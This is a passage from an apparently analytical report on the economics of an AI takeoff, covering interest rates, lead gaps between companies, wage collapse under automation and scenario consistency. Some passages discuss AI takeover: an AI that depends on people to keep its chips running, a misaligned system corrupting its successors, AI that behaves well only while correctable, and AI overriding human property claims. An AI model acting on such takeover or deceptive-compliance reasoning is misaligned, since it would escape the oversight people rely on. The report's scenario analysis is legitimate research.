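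*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which households' wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labour they will control, so they compete to become richer beforehand. If AI labour is divided in proportion to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without the competition. The return on productive capital doesn't rise to match, because households accept a lower return in exchange for a larger share of AI labour later. High interest rates could therefore reflect competition for control of AI labour as well as hopes of growth or fears of extinction.

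*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) applies the argument to long-term assets in general, including US Treasury bonds. In one respect, these bonds are a better test than AI companies' shares, which can rise because investors expect one company to beat its rivals. Beliefs about AI affect Treasury bonds mainly by changing what people expect for the whole economy. But a change in bond prices alone can't show whether investors expect people to become richer or to die out.

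### When only people or only chips are lost

The models above mostly assume that a catastrophe kills everyone. The Jones research equation can also cover partial catastrophes, though the calculations that follow are this report's own.

Before the takeoff, people do all the research. During it, suppose people and AI each do half of the tasks and that the elasticity of substitution between their work is 0.5. Afterwards, AI does everything. With λ = 1, so that progress is proportional to research effort, the pace of progress just after a catastrophe, relative to the pace just before it, is

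| What is lost | Before the takeoff | During the takeoff | After the takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the people | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| All people | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Half of the chips | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| All chips | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first column omits the computing power that human researchers need for experiments. After the takeoff, all research labour comes from chips and software, so the number of people no longer affects the growth rate. Losing chips slows progress but doesn't change r, so it delays an explosion without preventing one. In the earlier case with r = 2, losing nine-tenths of the chips at the start would delay the singularity from 3.4 years to 34 years.

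The upper half of the last column holds only if machines do the physical work as well as the research, as in Binder's self-reproducing economy. If AI could do all the research but people still ran the power stations and replaced broken equipment, the chips would stop working soon after the people died, and progress would end. An AI system that wanted to keep improving would therefore depend on living people for longer than the research equation implies.

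Output similarly understates the loss of people. In Restrepo's model, people produce one-eleventh of output once the economy has ten times the computing power needed to replace them. If everyone died, output would fall by 9 per cent, and an economy growing by 30 per cent a year would make that up in about four months. If the economy had a thousand times the computing power needed to replace people, output would fall by only 0.1 per cent.

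Growth might even speed up. In Trammell and Korinek's example of machines that make more machines, the stock of machines grows by 20 per cent a year because the owners reinvest only 40 per cent of what it produces. If the owners died and the machines reinvested everything, the stock would grow by 50 per cent a year.

Output per person is no better as a measure of welfare, because it would nearly double if half the people died and the rest inherited the machines. Jones instead multiplies the number of people by the well-being of each. The table compares the three measures in an economy with ten times the computing power needed to replace its workers. Its figures are based on a γ of 2, equal shares of output for everyone and starting consumption equal to today's American average.

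| Measure | Everyone dies | Half of the people die | Half of the computing power is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | −9% | −5% | −45% |
| Output per person | no one left | +91% | −45% |
| Total well-being | −100% | −46% | −14% |

Losing half the computing power is five times as bad as human extinction in terms of total output, but it is the mildest of the three catastrophes by total well-being.

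## How speed and survival assumptions combine into scenarios

The speed of a takeoff affects who is ahead when it ends, and therefore who might own the machines or write the rules afterwards. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 2^(3/12), or about 1.2, times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 2³, or 8, times as capable.

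In the September calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's capability index. If capability here means algorithmic efficiency, the smaller of these gaps, a factor of 1.2, equals roughly one point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. A factor of 8 equals 13 or 14 points, most of the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

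The returns to research, r, determine whether the gap keeps widening. The table shows the earlier worked cases, in which the first doubling takes a year, with a three-month delay added.

| Years since the leader started | Lead with r = 2 | Lead with r = 1 | Lead with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 times | 1.19 times | 1.14 times |
| 2 | 1.38 times | 1.19 times | 1.09 times |
| 3 | 2.6 times | 1.19 times | 1.07 times |
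| 3.3 | 10 times | 1.19 times | 1.06 times |

If AI progress accelerates, a company that was nearly level with the leader can within months fall too far behind to catch up, whereas a three-month lag matters less every year if progress keeps slowing. Ord therefore expects self-improving AI to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, although the minimum time between AI generations would eventually stop the gap from widening.

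A lead gives a company a larger advantage in a fast takeoff, but it doesn't last any longer. A company that is three months ahead can pause for at most three months to check its systems before its rival catches up. On Noahpinion, Smith argues that slowing AI down would achieve little if an explosion is possible, because halving the pace would only move it from, say, 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. But halving the pace would also mean that a company loses less by pausing for safety. If the doubling time goes from one month to two, the advantage from a three-month lead shrinks from a factor of 8 to a factor of 2.8.

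### Which country or company gets ahead

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill connect the distribution of power to which feedback loop drives the acceleration. AI might improve only its own software, it might also improve chip technology so that each new chip does more, or it might take over chip production as well so that the number of chips grows faster. Loops that include physical steps start more slowly but could still become very fast, even if progress from software alone stalls.

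Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect an explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in one company or country, because it needs only chips that already exist. An explosion that also includes chip production would involve many industries and countries. Faster progress in chip technology would probably give power to an intermediate number of firms, since chip designers and the makers of chip-production machines are in several countries.

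Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a lead in AI could become economic dominance without any war. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. The essay instead considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

Y₀ is output at the start, and k determines how strongly size affects growth. Suppose one group of countries produces 60 per cent of world output, another produces 40 per cent, and they don't trade with each other. The larger group's share rises to 86 per cent by the time it has grown tenfold, and to 98 per cent by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

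The starting share matters because the other countries can trade among themselves. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it by forming a single bloc. To outgrow such a bloc, a country would first need more than half of world output. The essay presents this as possible for a leader in AI, citing Britain, whose share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent.

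Copying is the most serious obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world. American AI systems would be most useful in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An American system might direct German workers as they build robots in a German factory. If several AI companies competed for that business, much of the profit could stay in Germany along with the robots. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely form of that effort is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends existing export controls on AI chips.

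A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks a country could stay ahead with much less effort, because spying, leaks and ordinary copying happen at a human pace. On this view, a country that progresses 100 times as fast as normal won't be copied 100 times as fast. The disagreement is about whether the delay in copying shrinks along with the doubling time. If copying always takes a year, followers are a factor of 2 behind when technology doubles yearly and a factor of 4,096 behind when it doubles monthly. If AI systems can do the spying and reverse engineering, the delay may shrink too, and the gap could stay small.

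### What else changes with speed

Cunningham and colleagues expect five effects from a rapid acceleration: gaps between companies and states, transition costs, slow institutions, uneven progress and less time for safeguards. They model only uneven progress, by distinguishing between narrow and broad capabilities, and argue for the other four in prose. The model is consistent with breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields, but it doesn't cover how such an imbalance would affect society.

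The "China Shock", in which Chinese imports rapidly displaced American manufacturing workers, is one example of transition costs. Some economists think the harm was greater because the change was so fast. Suppose a fifth of all workers have to change occupation, and the economy can retrain and rehire 2 per cent of the workforce each year. If the change takes ten years, all of them have new jobs by the end, but if it takes two, 16 per cent of the workforce is still waiting for one.

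Slow institutions matter for a similar reason. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. If that century took four years, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after 50 years' worth of progress. Cunningham and colleagues add that rapid change might give political elites a temporary surge in power, which they could use to take control of the institutions meant to restrain them.

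The lead calculation is a simple model of capability gaps between firms and states. It leaves out how much military or political power better software would bring, which also depends on chips, factories and whether rivals can retaliate.

A fast takeoff could undermine safeguards in more specific ways than by leaving too little time. Ord points out that bigger jumps between released models would remove the chance to learn from harm done by moderately capable systems. A single misaligned system that helped build its successors could also corrupt all of them. The usual equations for a takeoff include neither mechanism.

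### When wages collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives a detailed model of one harm from rapid AI progress, its effect on wages. The model divides work into small tasks and ranks them by complexity. Korinek and Suh prefer to measure complexity by how much computing power a machine needs to do each task. As technology improves, machines can do more complex tasks. People can do every task, and the tasks are hard to substitute for one another.

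Automation first raises wages and then lowers them. The table uses Korinek and Suh's production formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and ten units of capital per worker. One unit of capital is as productive as one worker on any task that machines can do.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 90% | 11 | 1.2 |
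| 91% or more | 11 | 1 |

At first, automation makes people's work more valuable, because machines make everything else plentiful while people concentrate on the tasks only they can do. Once machines can do more than 70 per cent of tasks, too many workers compete for too few tasks. At 91 per cent (ten-elevenths), some workers have to take jobs machines can also do, and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. From then on, output is proportional to capital plus labour, as in Restrepo's model.

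More capital postpones the collapse in wages. With 100 units of capital per worker, the collapse wouldn't be complete until machines could do 99 per cent of tasks. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation, which leaves fewer tasks that only people can do, and investment, which makes human work scarcer relative to machines. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race.

| Scenario | What they assume about tasks | Output | Wages |
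|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Complexity has no upper limit, and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year | Grows by about 2% a year | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Complexity has a limit, which machines reach in 20 years | Eventually grows by 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before the limit |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines reach the limit in 5 years | The same growth, but sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
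| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains | Rises quickly, then depends on slower automation | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a later summary of these scenarios, identifies the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between them. The two AGI scenarios end with the same growth rate because, under full automation, growth depends only on the return to capital and how willing people are to save. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the rate is (50% − 10% − 4%)/2, or 18 per cent a year. Capital produces 50 per cent of its value each year and loses 10 per cent to wear, people discount the future by 4 per cent a year, and the 2 measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

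If task complexity has no limit, wage growth depends on the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. With the same parameters, wages grow at twice this automation rate until it reaches 9 per cent, when wages grow by 18 per cent a year. Faster automation leaves too little time to build capital. At an automation rate of 12 per cent, wages grow by only 12 per cent, and above 18 per cent they collapse. Korinek and Suh sometimes attribute lasting wage growth to a thick tail of complex tasks and sometimes to slow automation. In this formula the two have the same effect, because both reduce the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year.

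The automation rates in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, 1.7 and 4 per cent, are well within the range where wages rise, but Tadepalli's estimate for AI research, 69 per cent, is far outside it. If tasks across the whole economy were automated even a third that fast, this model would predict a collapse in wages. In the model, wages can therefore rise even if AI research is automated quickly, as long as automation across the wider economy is slow.

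Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse. Korinek and Suh rerun the business-as-usual scenario with a tenth of national income going to these resources. Wages then peak after about ten years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than the equivalent capital, even though machines still can't do many tasks. Automated research improves the outlook, because better technology raises the returns to both workers and capital.

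Nobody in these simulations becomes poor when wages collapse, because one representative household, which lives forever, supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. Its total income keeps rising. The scenarios are therefore useful for studying how machines affect wages, but whether a person who owns no capital could pay the rent depends on assumptions that Korinek and Suh don't vary.

### Five possible worlds

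Each column of the table describes a possible world, the assumptions behind it, and an observation that would count against it. Some of these worlds could occur in sequence. For example, research might accelerate while the economy lags, and the economy might catch up ten years later.

| | Research accelerates but the economy lags | The whole economy accelerates and people own it | The acceleration fizzles | People lose control | A partial catastrophe interrupts the takeoff |
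|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Returns to research** | r for software is above 1 | Software, hardware and economic loops are strong enough together | r is below 1 or soon falls below it | Any value, but a high r leaves less time to react | Any value, but acceleration can resume if r is still above 1 |
| **Computing power** | Existing chips are enough for research | Grows along with output | Grows too slowly to keep progress accelerating | People can no longer switch it off | Much of it is lost or can't be maintained |
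| **Output** | Physical and hard-to-check work improves slowly | Machines do nearly all work, including building machines | Gets a limited boost | Can grow without benefiting people | Falls or stalls |
| **Ownership** | Present laws hold, and AI companies gain first | Courts and governments can enforce people's claims | Changes slowly | People's claims no longer bind AI | Some owners survive, but may lose their property |
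| **Hazard** | Stays low while AI outpaces institutions | Stays low during and after the takeoff | Existing risks continue | High at the takeover or rising afterwards | High before machines can maintain themselves |
| **Evidence against it** | Productivity soon accelerates in many industries | Better AI doesn't speed up the building of factories and power plants | Progress keeps accelerating with fixed chips and staff | People can still overrule far more capable AI at little cost | Research continues through severe losses of people or chips |

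The lagging economy and the fizzle are hard to tell apart at first. In both, AI research speeds up while national output hardly changes. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled is consistent with either scenario. Only continued acceleration with fixed staff and chips would distinguish them.

A takeoff in which the whole economy accelerates takes longer, which improves the prospects for widespread ownership. Countries that supply factories, minerals or electricity would have something to bargain with, and governments would have a few years to adjust taxes. But a slow takeoff could still make a few owners extremely rich. In the earlier wealth-share calculation, a persistent difference in growth rates was enough to do this.

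People could lose control at almost any speed. A fast takeoff makes a sudden loss more likely, because one system can get far ahead before anyone has tested it properly. Growiec and Prettner expect differences in intelligence between rival AI systems to compound until one dominates the others. In the lead calculation, that happens only if r is above 1 or one system acquires computing power faster than its rivals. If r is below 1, rivals stay close, so the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is easier to imagine than a takeover by a single system.

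If people kept overruling increasingly capable AI systems without difficulty, that would be evidence against a loss of control, but it would be hard to interpret. Growiec and Prettner expect AI trained on human feedback to do whatever earns the reward, which may include behaving well only while people can correct it. Successful corrections are better evidence when the AI had a real opportunity to resist them.

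A catastrophe that destroys one company's chips may change who leads the takeoff without ending it. Suppose two companies have equal numbers of chips, r is 2, and the leader is three years into the earlier worked example and three months ahead of its rival. The leader needs about five more months to reach the singularity, and the rival needs about eight. If the leader loses nine-tenths of its chips, it needs about four years instead, and the rival overtakes it in a little over three months. To interrupt the takeoff everywhere, a catastrophe would have to hit something all developers depend on, such as electricity or the people who keep data centres running.

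The risk of war may depend on the speed of the takeoff. Forethought deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop one country from pulling ahead. They have little reason to attack if a three-month lead gives that country a 1.2-fold advantage that is shrinking. If they expect the advantage to reach tenfold and keep growing, they may decide they have to act before it does. A model that treats speed and the risk of war as independent will therefore underestimate the chance that a fast takeoff is interrupted.

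### Assumptions that contradict each other

Some combinations of assumptions fail because they count payoffs that nobody would be alive to receive. Suppose a share in an AI company would pay $10 in a world without advanced AI, $100 if AI makes everyone rich, and $1,000 if AI kills everyone and the company's machines go on producing. An investor puts the probabilities at 70, 20 and 10 per cent. The average payoff is $127, but $100 of that comes from the scenario in which everyone is dead. Counting that scenario's payoff as zero lowers the average to $27.

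Even $27 is too high. If people in the rich world consume ten times as much as they do now, and well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, an extra $100 is worth as much to them as an extra $10 today. The share is then worth about $9 before discounting. So growth in machine output after human extinction can't justify a high share price.

High share prices aren't evidence of safety. If extinction becomes more likely and the relative odds of the other outcomes don't change, long-term shares and bonds lose the same proportion of their value, so their relative price stays the same. Real interest rates do respond, as Chow and colleagues argue.

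Human ownership would not protect people after the irreversible takeover that Growiec and Prettner describe. Shareholders could still be listed in a register and governments could still pass tax laws, but the AI would decide whether either had any effect. A forecast that relies on a capital tax to spread the gains must also assume that someone can make AI systems, or the people who control them, pay it.

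Scenarios can also contradict themselves on timing. A software-only explosion can happen within months because it uses existing chips, but robots can't become widespread in that time. In Binder's simulations, electricity generation alone takes about four years to double. Anyone who combines monthly doublings of software with an economy run entirely by machines has to explain who builds and repairs the machines until there are enough robots to do it.

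Forecasts of falling wages can also conflict with forecasts of bottlenecks. If the economy can't grow faster because only people can do certain tasks, workers who can do them should be scarce and well paid. Korinek and Suh give two ways in which wages might fall anyway. Capital might be too scarce for a few years, as in their scenario with a bout of automation. Or workers might differ in skill, so that automation devalues most people's labour while a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns more and more. Without one of these additions, it is inconsistent to argue that human labour is too scarce for rapid growth and also so abundant that pay will collapse.

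A constant yearly risk is hard to reconcile with a takeoff that compresses ten years of inventions into one, unless very little of the danger comes from the inventions.
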